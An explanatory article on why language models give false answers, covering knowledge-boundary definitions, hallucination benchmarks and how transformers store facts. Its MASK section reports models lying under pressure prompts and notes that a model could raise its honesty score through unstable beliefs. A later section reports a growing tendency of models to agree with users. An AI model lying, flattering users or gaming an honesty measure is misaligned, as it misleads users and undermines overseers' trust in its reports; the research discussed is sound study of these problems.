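# Why language models give untruthful and inaccurate answers: the limits of what they store and what they use

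## What does it mean for a language model to know something, and how can it go wrong?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them factual questions much as they would consult a search engine or an encyclopedia. The models answer many of these questions correctly from memory alone. They also get some wrong, usually in the same fluent and confident tone, so the wording of an answer gives little hint of whether it is correct. Researchers call a plausible, confidently stated falsehood a hallucination.

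A model may make such an error because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but fails to produce it when the question is asked in a certain form. If it never learned the fact, answering at all is a further failure, since it could have said "I don't know" (researchers call this abstention). More training or a web search can supply a missing fact, but neither is the obvious fix when the model already holds the fact. Telling these cases apart requires a test of whether a model knows something, and that test must be defined carefully because a model contains no list of facts that anyone could read.

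### Training and sampling

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. After enough text about Australia, the parameters link Canberra with the country's capital because that link improves the model's predictions, even though nobody entered the fact directly. Researchers call what is stored this way parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from text that a user supplies in the prompt or that the system finds by searching.

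A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, as in an exam paper. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two steps of post-training that usually turn the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Most of the language model's knowledge of the world comes from pretraining, and post-training mainly changes how the model uses it. Human raters can also rank a false response highly.

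The finished assistant still works by probabilities. For any prompt it produces a probability for each possible next token; the software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q*, written P(a|q), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the ones before. Suppose that a model gives "Canberra" 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2 when someone asks for the capital of Australia. Of ten people who ask, about seven will get the right answer and two will read that it is Sydney. The operator can instead make the software pick the most probable token every time. That removes the variation, though where "Sydney" happens to lead, everybody now gets the wrong city. One answer is therefore a single draw, and weak evidence of what the model knows. (Whether such probabilities match how often the model is right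 is a separate matter, which researchers call calibration.)

### Knowing as a matter of phrasings and thresholds

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) defines knowing in terms of these probabilities. It represents a fact as a set Q of question-and-answer pairs, covering every way of asking for the fact, each with its correct answer. The model passes a pair (q, a) if the probability it gives the correct answer, P(a|q), is above some threshold ε. Since nobody can try every phrasing, a real test uses a subset Q̂ of Q.

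A knowledge boundary is the line between what a model knows and what it does not, and Li and colleagues define three nested ones. The outward boundary contains the facts for which the model passes every phrasing in Q̂, and is the only one an experimenter observes directly. The parametric boundary contains the facts for which the model passes at least one phrasing in the full set Q, even if nobody has tried that phrasing. The universal boundary contains everything that people know and can put into questions and answers. These boundaries separate four types of knowledge. In the formulas, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one".

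- Prompt-agnostic known knowledge: the model passes every phrasing that the testers try. ∀(q, a) ∈ Q̂: P(a|q) > ε.
- Prompt-sensitive known knowledge: the model passes some phrasing but fails at least one of those that the testers try. ∃(q, a) ∈ Q: P(a|q) > ε, and ∃(q, a) ∈ Q̂: P(a|q) < ε.
- Model-specific unknown knowledge: people know the fact, but the model fails every possible phrasing. Q is not empty, and ∀(q, a) ∈ Q: P(a|q) < ε.
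- Model-agnostic unknown knowledge: nobody knows the answer, so no correct pair exists. Q = ∅.

We can return to the Canberra example with a threshold of 0.5 and three hypothetical models. The probabilities of the right answer below are invented, and we assume for now that these three phrasings are the only ones.

| Phrasing | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
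| The capital of Australia is the city of … | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Name the city that serves as Australia's capital. | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Model A passes on every phrasing, so the fact counts as known. Model B also stores the fact but fails on the last phrasing, so the fact counts as known but prompt-sensitive. Model C fails on every phrasing, so the fact counts as unknown. A model can still get a known fact wrong or an unknown one right. If a hundred people asked each model the last question, about 26 would get an answer other than Canberra from model A, and about 22 would get Canberra from model C. The labels also depend on the threshold. At 0.8, the fact becomes prompt-sensitive for model A, and at 0.4 it becomes prompt-sensitive for model C, which then passes on one phrasing.

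Suppose someone adds a fourth phrasing, "Which is Australia's capital: Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne?", and model C reaches 0.55 on it. The fact would then count as known instead of unknown, even though the model is the same. The new question also contains the answer, and a random guess among its three options would be right a third of the time.

### How much one good phrasing proves

The rule that one success is enough comes from an earlier paper by Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*. They set the probability threshold above 0.5, so the correct answer must be more probable than all its rivals combined. In their experiments, the share of facts a model got right depended heavily on how the phrasings were chosen. They tested a small version of LLaMA2, an open model from Meta, on PARAREL, a collection of simple facts with several handwritten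 phrasings for each. The model got 34% of the facts right when they picked one phrasing at random, and 55% when success on any of the phrasings counted. They then wrote an algorithm that starts from a question and changes its wording step by step to raise the probability of the correct answer, with a penalty for drifting from the original meaning. These optimised prompts raised the figure to 71%. For GPT-2, a much weaker model, the corresponding figures were 9%, 18% and 48%.

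An algorithm that steers towards the correct answer might plant that answer instead of retrieving it. To check, Yin and colleagues ran the same search on a set of false facts, which a search that only retrieves stored facts should not produce. LLaMA2 gave the false answer in 1.3% of cases with one phrasing and in 3.4% with optimised prompts, too few for planting to explain a rise from 34% to 71%. The check is less good at catching lucky guesses. A model that answers "French" when asked for the native language of a person with a French name will often be right without having stored anything about the person. Because the false facts are implausible, testing them doesn't measure how often this happens.

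Luck is easiest to see in true-or-false questions, where a correct answer is very weak evidence that the model knows the fact. LLaMA2 accepted 44% of the true statements and 36% of the false ones when accepting any phrasing of a statement again counted.

It is just as hard to show that a model does not know a fact. A tester would have to try everything in Q, and a failed search may only mean that the tester searched badly. Even which of two models scores higher can depend on the method. On PARAREL, LLaMA2 and Vicuna, a chat model of the same size, were level when tested with one phrasing. Vicuna led by almost three points when the prompt included worked examples and a correct answer to any phrasing counted, but LLaMA2 led by nearly two with optimised prompts.

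A smaller difficulty is that some answers have several correct forms. If a model asked who invented the telephone gives "Bell" a probability of 0.4 and "Alexander Graham Bell" 0.4, it is right 80% of the time, yet neither answer exceeds a threshold of 0.5. Testers can add up the probabilities of equivalent answers, but the formulas treat each question-answer pair separately. Other definitions of knowing avoid some of this. For instance, the WikiProfile benchmark separately tests whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it.

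The permissive rule is useful for finding the origin of an error. If some fair phrasing brings a fact out, the model's failures on other phrasings are failures of recall, and teaching it the fact again would not address them. However, the rule does not justify calling a fact "unknown" after a handful of phrasings fail to elicit it.

### Lacking a fact and being unaware of it

All these tests measure whether a model can produce a fact, but not whether it behaves differently when it lacks one. The known-unknown quadrant, an older and informal scheme, covers both by sorting facts according to whether the model knows them and whether it is aware of knowing or not knowing them. "Aware" here need only mean that the model answers when it has the fact and abstains or signals doubt when it doesn't. A known unknown is then a fact that the model lacks and declines to state. With an unknown unknown,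 the model also lacks the fact but gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Li and colleagues fit their four types into the quadrant. Prompt-agnostic knowledge becomes the known knowns, prompt-sensitive knowledge the unknown knowns, and both kinds of unknown knowledge go under known unknowns. They leave the unknown unknowns undefined because they consider them too little explored. The fit is poor because their formulas don't measure awareness. Model C above satisfies the formula for model-specific unknown knowledge whether it abstains or confidently answers Sydney. Users worry about the second case, which belongs under the unknown unknowns. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (2025), a paper on chatbots that give emotional support, does use that category, and proposes shrinking it by having the model acknowledge what it lacks.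 A classification of errors needs to include awareness as well as knowledge, since a model can get better at abstaining without learning any new facts.

### Three kinds of undesired behaviour

Li and colleagues go on to sort what goes wrong in practice, and they match each kind of behaviour to a type of knowledge.

First, the context can induce an untruthful answer. A model that correctly names Canberra when asked only for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" when a user writes, "My teacher says Sydney is the capital of Australia. Which city is it?" Here the fact is prompt-sensitive because the model has stored it but fails to use it under this wording. Even when the context contains nothing false, irrelevant details can lead a model to a wrong answer, especially when they are close in subject to the question.

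Factual hallucinations are false statements about the world that nothing in the prompt suggested. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model asked about the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower answers that the construction wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Li and colleagues attribute hallucinations to model-specific unknown knowledge, meaning knowledge that a particular model lacks. The causes they name are thin coverage of specialised fields such as medicine and law, training data that stop at a certain date, and overconfidence on unfamiliar subjects.

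A false statement alone does not show whether the model lacked the fact. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. Text about Bell and the telephone is so common that the model has very probably stored the right name, and Huang and colleagues trace errors of this sort to how models express facts as well as how they capture and store them. Li and colleagues give LLaMA2 as an example of outdated knowledge, because it tends to answer from earlier years such as 2019 even though its training data run to 2022. If the later information was in those data, the model may well have stored it and still answer with the older version.

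Some authors, including Huang and colleagues, use "hallucination" even more broadly, to include cases where a model departs from the text it was given. For example, a summary might place the source of the Nile in a mountain range when the original passage placed it in the Great Lakes region. This kind of error does not depend on what the model knows, because the right answer was in the prompt.

The remaining kind of behaviour is giving a truthful but undesired answer. For example, someone asks when the war ended, without naming a war, and the model replies "1945". The date is correct for one war, but nothing in the question indicates that war. Or someone asks whether a country should build nuclear power stations, and the model presents only one side of the case. Li and colleagues classify both ambiguous and controversial questions as model-agnostic unknown knowledge, the type for which nobody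 knows the answer.

Many of these questions do not fit that type. The question about the war has a well-documented answer for each war the user might have meant, but it doesn't specify which one. In Li and colleagues' terms, it has several competing non-empty sets Q rather than an empty one. A controversial question, such as the one about the power stations, has too many answers, each with its defenders, and often the relevant facts are known and the dispute is about values. A question that does fit the type is what Julius Caesar dreamt on a particular night. The difference matters because Li and colleagues propose refusal and clarifying questions as the remedies for the whole type. A clarifying question would resolve which war the user meant, but it would not help with Caesar's dream. For the power stations, a fair account of the disagreement would help more than either remedy.

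The formal definition is also imprecise here. Li and colleagues draw all four types from the set of things known to humans, but then define one of them as unknown to humans. When Q is empty, a model trivially passes every phrasing in it, so the formula for prompt-agnostic known knowledge includes questions that nobody can answer. Requiring Q to be non-empty would fix this. A result that a model works out before any person does is harder to classify. Li and colleagues generally assume that models know nothing beyond what people know, though they allow for exceptions, and none of the four types covers such an exception.

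### Inaccuracy, untruthfulness and lying

A language model that gives a false answer usually hasn't lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's belief (B) from the statement it makes under pressure (S). A belief here is the answer the model gives to neutral questions, provided that it stays the same on repetition and agrees with the answers to related questions. Comparing belief and statement with the truth (T) separates inaccuracy, untruthfulness and lying. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false (B ≠ T). A statement is untruthful if it is false (S ≠ T), whatever the model believes. The model lies if its statement contradicts its belief (S ≠ B) and it intends somebody to accept the statement as true. For example, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is inaccurate and untruthful, but honest. If it has the same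 belief but says "Canberra" in order to deceive, it is lying, even though the statement is true.

MASK puts this into practice with 1,500 examples, each with a proposition, the correct value and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state something else. One proposition concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The evaluators ask the model for the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions as a check. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. In a sample of 150 examples, human labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

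Lying and inaccuracy did vary separately. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty if anything fell (−0.60). GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. These figures are from early 2025, and the best models now score far better. The top honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard is about 96%, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party page that charts results from an Anthropic system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is the share of examples without a lie, so it also credits evasive replies and cases where the model has no stable belief. According to Scale Labs, such cases are roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model can therefore raise its score by having less stable beliefs, and a high score does not mean that it told the truth in all those examples.

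Whether a MASK "lie" is really a lie depends partly on intent, which the comparison of answers does not test. Ren and colleagues build intent into the scenarios and do not check for it separately. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, object that a model may be playing a part. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, which reads more like fiction than an attempt to fool anyone. Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use. Most of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than a control set from real applications. This evidence is weaker than the stage directions, because the question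 itself suggests that the prompts may be artificial.

The other untested assumption is that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim afterwards. This did not happen when they told it only to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false statement was honest. Ren and colleagues recognized this risk and excluded prompts that offer "new evidence" for a falsehood. After GPT-4o had answered, they also removed the pressure and asked whether it had told the truth; its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This is fair support for the labels in most examples, but it helps much less with the user whose teacher believes the answer is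 Sydney. That prompt presents the false claim as information, so a model that repeats it may be deferring to the user, or may have also changed its answers to every related question for the rest of the conversation.

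## How often do current models give false answers?

A language model's error rate depends on how obscure the questions are, whether the model is allowed to decline to answer, whether it can search the web, and what the testers count as an error. Published figures for leading models of 2025 and 2026 range from about 1% to well over half.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with three scores that are easy to confuse. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences, and each has one short, exact answer. The model has to answer from its parameters alone, without search or documents. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then compares each answer with a reference answer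 and puts it in one of four classes. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

If *c*, *p* and *i* are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and *a* is the number of abstentions, the scores are:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
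- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct.
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which runs from −100 to 100 and is positive if the model is right more often than wrong.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. Its denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 4% does not mean that 4% of the model's answers are false. The following invented example has two models, 100 questions and no partially correct answers.

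| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 36/40 = 90% | 24 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 10/50 = 20% | 40 |

Model A gets more questions right, but 36 of its 96 answers are false, compared with 10 of model B's 60. A ranks first on accuracy, which rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. The net score deducts a point for each wrong answer but none for an abstention, so B ranks first on that measure.

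The scoring has some odd effects. A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by answering less precisely, since answering 25 when the correct answer is 24.8 counts as partially correct. But a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model expresses doubt, as in "I think it's 28.0, but I'm not sure", although this would mislead a user less than a flat assertion.

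### The leading models in late 2026

On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 48 and 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

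Fable 5.1 was right on 68 questions in 100 and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22. It abstained or was partially correct on the other ten or so, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 70%. Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have been right on about 59 questions in 100 and wrong on only four or five. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers, but also more than four times as many false ones. On these figures, it is preferable only if a false answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

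Argon's 4% hallucination rate is also less impressive than it looks. Its net score was not among the top three, so with so few wrong answers it must have got fewer than half the questions right. The fewer it got right, the larger the share of its answers that were false. If it got 20 questions in 100 right, a 4% rate would mean about three wrong answers, so about one in seven of its answers would be false.

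In 2025, only three models had a net score above zero on the original version, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high thinking setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. These figures are not comparable with the new ones, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy to separate the models. According to Artificial Analysis, most models score lower on version 1.1 for this reason alone, so a drop between versions does not mean that a model got worse. Models have still improved since 2025, because the best score rose from under 5 to 54 while the questions got harder. This improvement does not seem to come from memorising the public questions, since scores on the public and private questions were almost identical on average across 86 models.

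These results don't measure how often models give false answers in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested them on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough. Most people ask easier questions, and many chatbots can look things up. The scores also don't separate facts a model lacks from facts it fails to recall, because each question has a single wording.

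### Longer answers with sources

People who consult a model about law or medicine often want more than a date or a number, and may ask for sources and then ask a further question. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in such conversations, using 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The model answers the opening question, another language model writes a natural follow-up, and the conversation continues for three turns. Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for each factual claim.

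An automatic judge, itself built on language models, then searches the web, opens the cited sources where it can and checks two things: whether the source exists and matches the details in the citation, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Both checks are strict. In the legal questions, for instance, a wrong year or page number fails the first, and a claim that the source supports only in part fails the second. The results therefore count careless citations as well as invented ones. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and checked up to five claims per answer. In programming, the judge reads the whole response and counts it as a hallucination if it contains even one wrong installation step, import or function call.

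Without web search, the lowest average across the four fields was 53.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with thinking, which worked through the question in text before answering. Claude Opus 4.5 had 60.0%. Web search cut these averages to 38.2% and 30.2%. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases with search than without (35.6% against 33.5%), as did Opus 4.5 on programming (29.0% against 25.7%).

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two checks separately:

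| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

The columns overlap because a claim can fail both checks. Even allowing for this overlap, with search, more than a fifth of the claims from Opus 4.5 cited a real, correctly identified paper that did not fully support them. This kind of error is harder to notice than an invented reference, since a user who looks up the paper will find it. Fan and colleagues suggest that models do better on titles because titles appear all over the web, whereas a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. They also found that the models could not directly open the PDF files their searches returned. In those cases, the error came from not reading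 the source rather than from failing to remember it.

In the three fields with citations, hallucinations became more common as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the text they process for the next answer. On the research questions, the share of incorrect references from the first answer that came up again later ranged from 4% for Opus 4.5 (10 of 256) to 20% for GPT-5.2 without thinking (34 of 166). Most did not return, so direct repetition explains only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have asked for more obscure details. In programming, hallucinations became less common as the conversation went on, because those conversations tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing a single function.

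In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues compared obscure subjects with invented ones. Their 350 short questions included some about little-known artworks and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others about artworks and papers they had made up. One asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which does not exist. The models abstained more often on the invented subjects and gave more false answers about the obscure ones. The proposed explanation is that an obscure subject appears in the training data enough to seem familiar but not enough to supply the answer. The programming results loosely fit this explanation. GPT-5 made errors in 29% of its responses about Python, one of the most widely used languages, and in 62% of those about Elixir, a much rarer one, but the difference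 was small for some other models, such as Opus 4.5.

Asking about a made-up name is therefore a poor way to test whether a chatbot gives false answers. A model that answers "I don't know" about an invented painter may still make up the size of a real but little-known painting.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025, and today's are probably better. Within each company's range, newer and larger models had lower rates. For instance, GPT-5 without thinking averaged 71.8%, while GPT-5.2 without thinking averaged 58.8%.

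### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Fan and colleagues also tested whether random word choice affected their results. When Opus 4.5 sampled its words normally instead of always taking the most probable one, its average changed only from 60.0% to 59.6%. Its answers to individual questions could still have varied between attempts.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests for this kind of inconsistency by checking whether a model solves a task, and slight variations of it, every time. Google's post *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (24 November 2026) describes 544 elementary prompts, made up of text and images, that cover 20 basic abilities. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

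*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering correctly every time on 92.4% of the groups of related questions. When one correct answer in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. Yin and colleagues found a much larger gap between answering correctly every time and answering correctly at least once when they varied the phrasing of their questions to LLaMA2. In both tests, many errors came from models that could give the right answer but did not always do so.

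A model can score 92.4% even if far fewer than 7.6% of its answers are wrong. If testers asked each question ten times and a model had a 99.2% chance of being right on each attempt, it would get all ten right for about 92% of the questions, although fewer than one answer in a hundred would be wrong. A model that was perfect on most questions and unreliable on a few could get the same score. The first model is a safe choice for a single query, but a program that relies on it for thousands of small steps would still run into errors regularly.

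The exam tests little stored knowledge. Reading the colours off a sign requires no knowledge of the world beyond the names of colours, and Rojas describes the other questions as simple arithmetic, reading comprehension and logic. Later versions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to everyday use. Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and adding those would lower the scores of the models people used to find them.

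### Have invented references disappeared?

The Russian journalist Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that in late 2026 a Stanford researcher and a colleague tested how long known weaknesses of language models last. They chose 50 widely cited behaviours from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025 and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had almost disappeared in the newer models, and the newest models almost never invented references. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

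Weaknesses lasted about 16 months on average. This average presumably covers only the weaknesses that disappeared, because about 60% of all the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication. Lifetimes varied widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, while a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" persisted for more than three years.

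Using the original prompts keeps the comparison fair over time, but it may make the improvement look larger than it is. Developers have good reason to fix widely cited failures, and the prompts may be in later training data. One of the tests was to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", which even strong models used to get wrong. A model could learn that answer without getting better at counting letters in other words.

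The Stanford study's result on references is consistent with the high rates in HalluHard. The study includes models released up to a year after those in HalluHard. It also looked at references to works that do not exist, whereas HalluHard's first check also counts citations of real sources as failures if a detail is wrong. Even by that stricter standard, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 failed on only about 7% of research claims when they had web search. The larger problem in HalluHard was claims that the cited source did not support. The Stanford result therefore does not show that citations have become reliable, since a model that no longer invents papers can still misreport real ones.

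Lawyers have submitted court filings that cite cases a chatbot made up. A rising count of such filings would be compatible with the Stanford result, because the count depends on how many filings lawyers draft with chatbots as well as on the error rate. If lawyers draft 1,000 filings with a chatbot and 2% contain an invented case, there are 20 bad filings. If use then grows to 10,000 filings and the share falls to 0.5%, there are 50, although the error rate is a quarter of what it was. Some lawyers also use older or free models, and a case may be counted months after the filing. The count probably misses subtler errors as well, because opposing counsel can establish with a quick search that a case does not exist, but has to read a real judgment to show that a brief misdescribes it. A rising count would still mean that the harm from invented citations was growing.

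### Automatic graders and developers' own figures

Most of these measurements use a language model to judge whether another model's answer was right. How much this matters depends on the task. In AA-Omniscience, the grader only has to compare a short answer with a reference answer. Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives they tried. It could be biased towards other Google models, but there is little room for bias when the right answer is a single number or name.

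Judging whether a reference is genuine is harder, especially if the judge has never come across the work. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models can tell real references from fabricated ones. Every model wrongly flagged a much larger share of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 than from 2021 to 2023, and flagged nearly all recent references as fabricated. This is probably because recent papers are scarce or absent in the training data, and the models treat unfamiliar papers as fabricated. HalluHard's judge can look papers up, so it should make this mistake less often, but it will still be wrong when a search fails to find a source that exists.

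The same study also shows that a narrow lead can reverse when the test is repeated. It tested two Anthropic models in May and again in September 2026, with the same prompt and settings. In both months they were 0.3 percentage points apart on a combined measure of detection, but a different model was ahead each time.

Developers tend to report much lower hallucination rates than outside testers. In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 with thinking and web browsing and measured rates of about 1% on LongFact and FActScore, two benchmarks that split a long answer into single facts and check each one. HalluHard reported a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model that also had web search. HalluHard uses specialised questions and also requires each cited source to support the claim in full, so the two results are compatible. However, OpenAI chose which tests to run and publish. Its 1% figure is useful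 for comparing its own models on the same benchmark, but it is a poor guide to how often someone who asks about case law or a little-known paper will get a false answer.

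## Which facts do models fail to store?

When a model gives the wrong size for a little-known painting, it may never have stored the right one. Researchers can't simply look up the fact in the model's parameters, so some trace how a model produces facts it has stored. Others train models on text containing a known number of facts and measure how much the models retain. Their results suggest that models mainly lack facts the training text seldom repeats and facts newer than that text.

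### How a model produces a stored fact

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process a prompt in a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates that vector in two steps. First, attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) computes a second update from the token's own vector alone. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines the probability of each possible next token.

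Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. Feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the stack add many attributes of the subject to the vector of the last token of its name, here "Music".
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", passes to the final token of the prompt.
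3. In the upper layers, attention carries the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple", from the subject's vector to the final token.

The idea that feed-forward layers work as a memory comes from an earlier paper, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. These layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Each consists of thousands of pairs of vectors, a key *k* and a value *v*. For an incoming vector *x*, leaving out a constant term, the layer's output is

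FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches key *i*, and *f* sets negative products to zero, so a value contributes only when its key matches. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealised example in which the input "Golden Gate Bridge" activates one unit, and a single large parameter connects that unit to "in San Francisco".

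Real models do not store one fact in each pair. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked annotators to look at the training texts that best matched each key. The annotators found a recurring pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and the layer's output was a blend of them. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's overall top word was not the top word of any single pair.

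In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which parts of the network matter for facts. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its vectors. They then reran it with random noise added to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. They repeated the noisy run, restoring one recorded vector at a time, and measured how much of the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle", returned.

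Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve what the model has stored about the subject, and that any one of those layers could hold a given fact.

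In 2023, Geva and colleagues disabled parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tested them on about 1,200 facts that each model got right. When they stopped the final token from drawing on the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers, which is why their account places the relation before the attribute. They also examined the words most strongly associated with the subject's vector, which for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In GPT-2 XL, switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut the share of such related words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

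The evidence for the last step is weaker. In GPT-2 XL, attention brought the model's answer to the top in 68% of cases, which leaves almost a third unexplained. In 30% of the successful cases, the parameters of an attention component also linked the subject to the answer, so some factual knowledge seems to be stored in attention as well.

### Whether a fact has one location

Meng and colleagues also changed the parameters of a single feed-forward layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard editing test, their method produced the new answer in 99.8% of cases. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the fact.

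Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there, but they worked almost equally well at every layer tried except the last. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet an edit at layer 6 usually overrode them. A successful edit therefore shows that a change at that layer can override the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there.

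Such edits may not change a fact in the ordinary sense either. After an edit to Canada's capital, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that edits carried over poorly to synonyms and reversed statements, and concluded that the edits had changed an association between particular words.

Where models store facts also seems to differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but found that Alibaba's Qwen-type models rely more on attention. This fits a training experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), in which models without feed-forward layers still stored almost as much per parameter after enough repetition.

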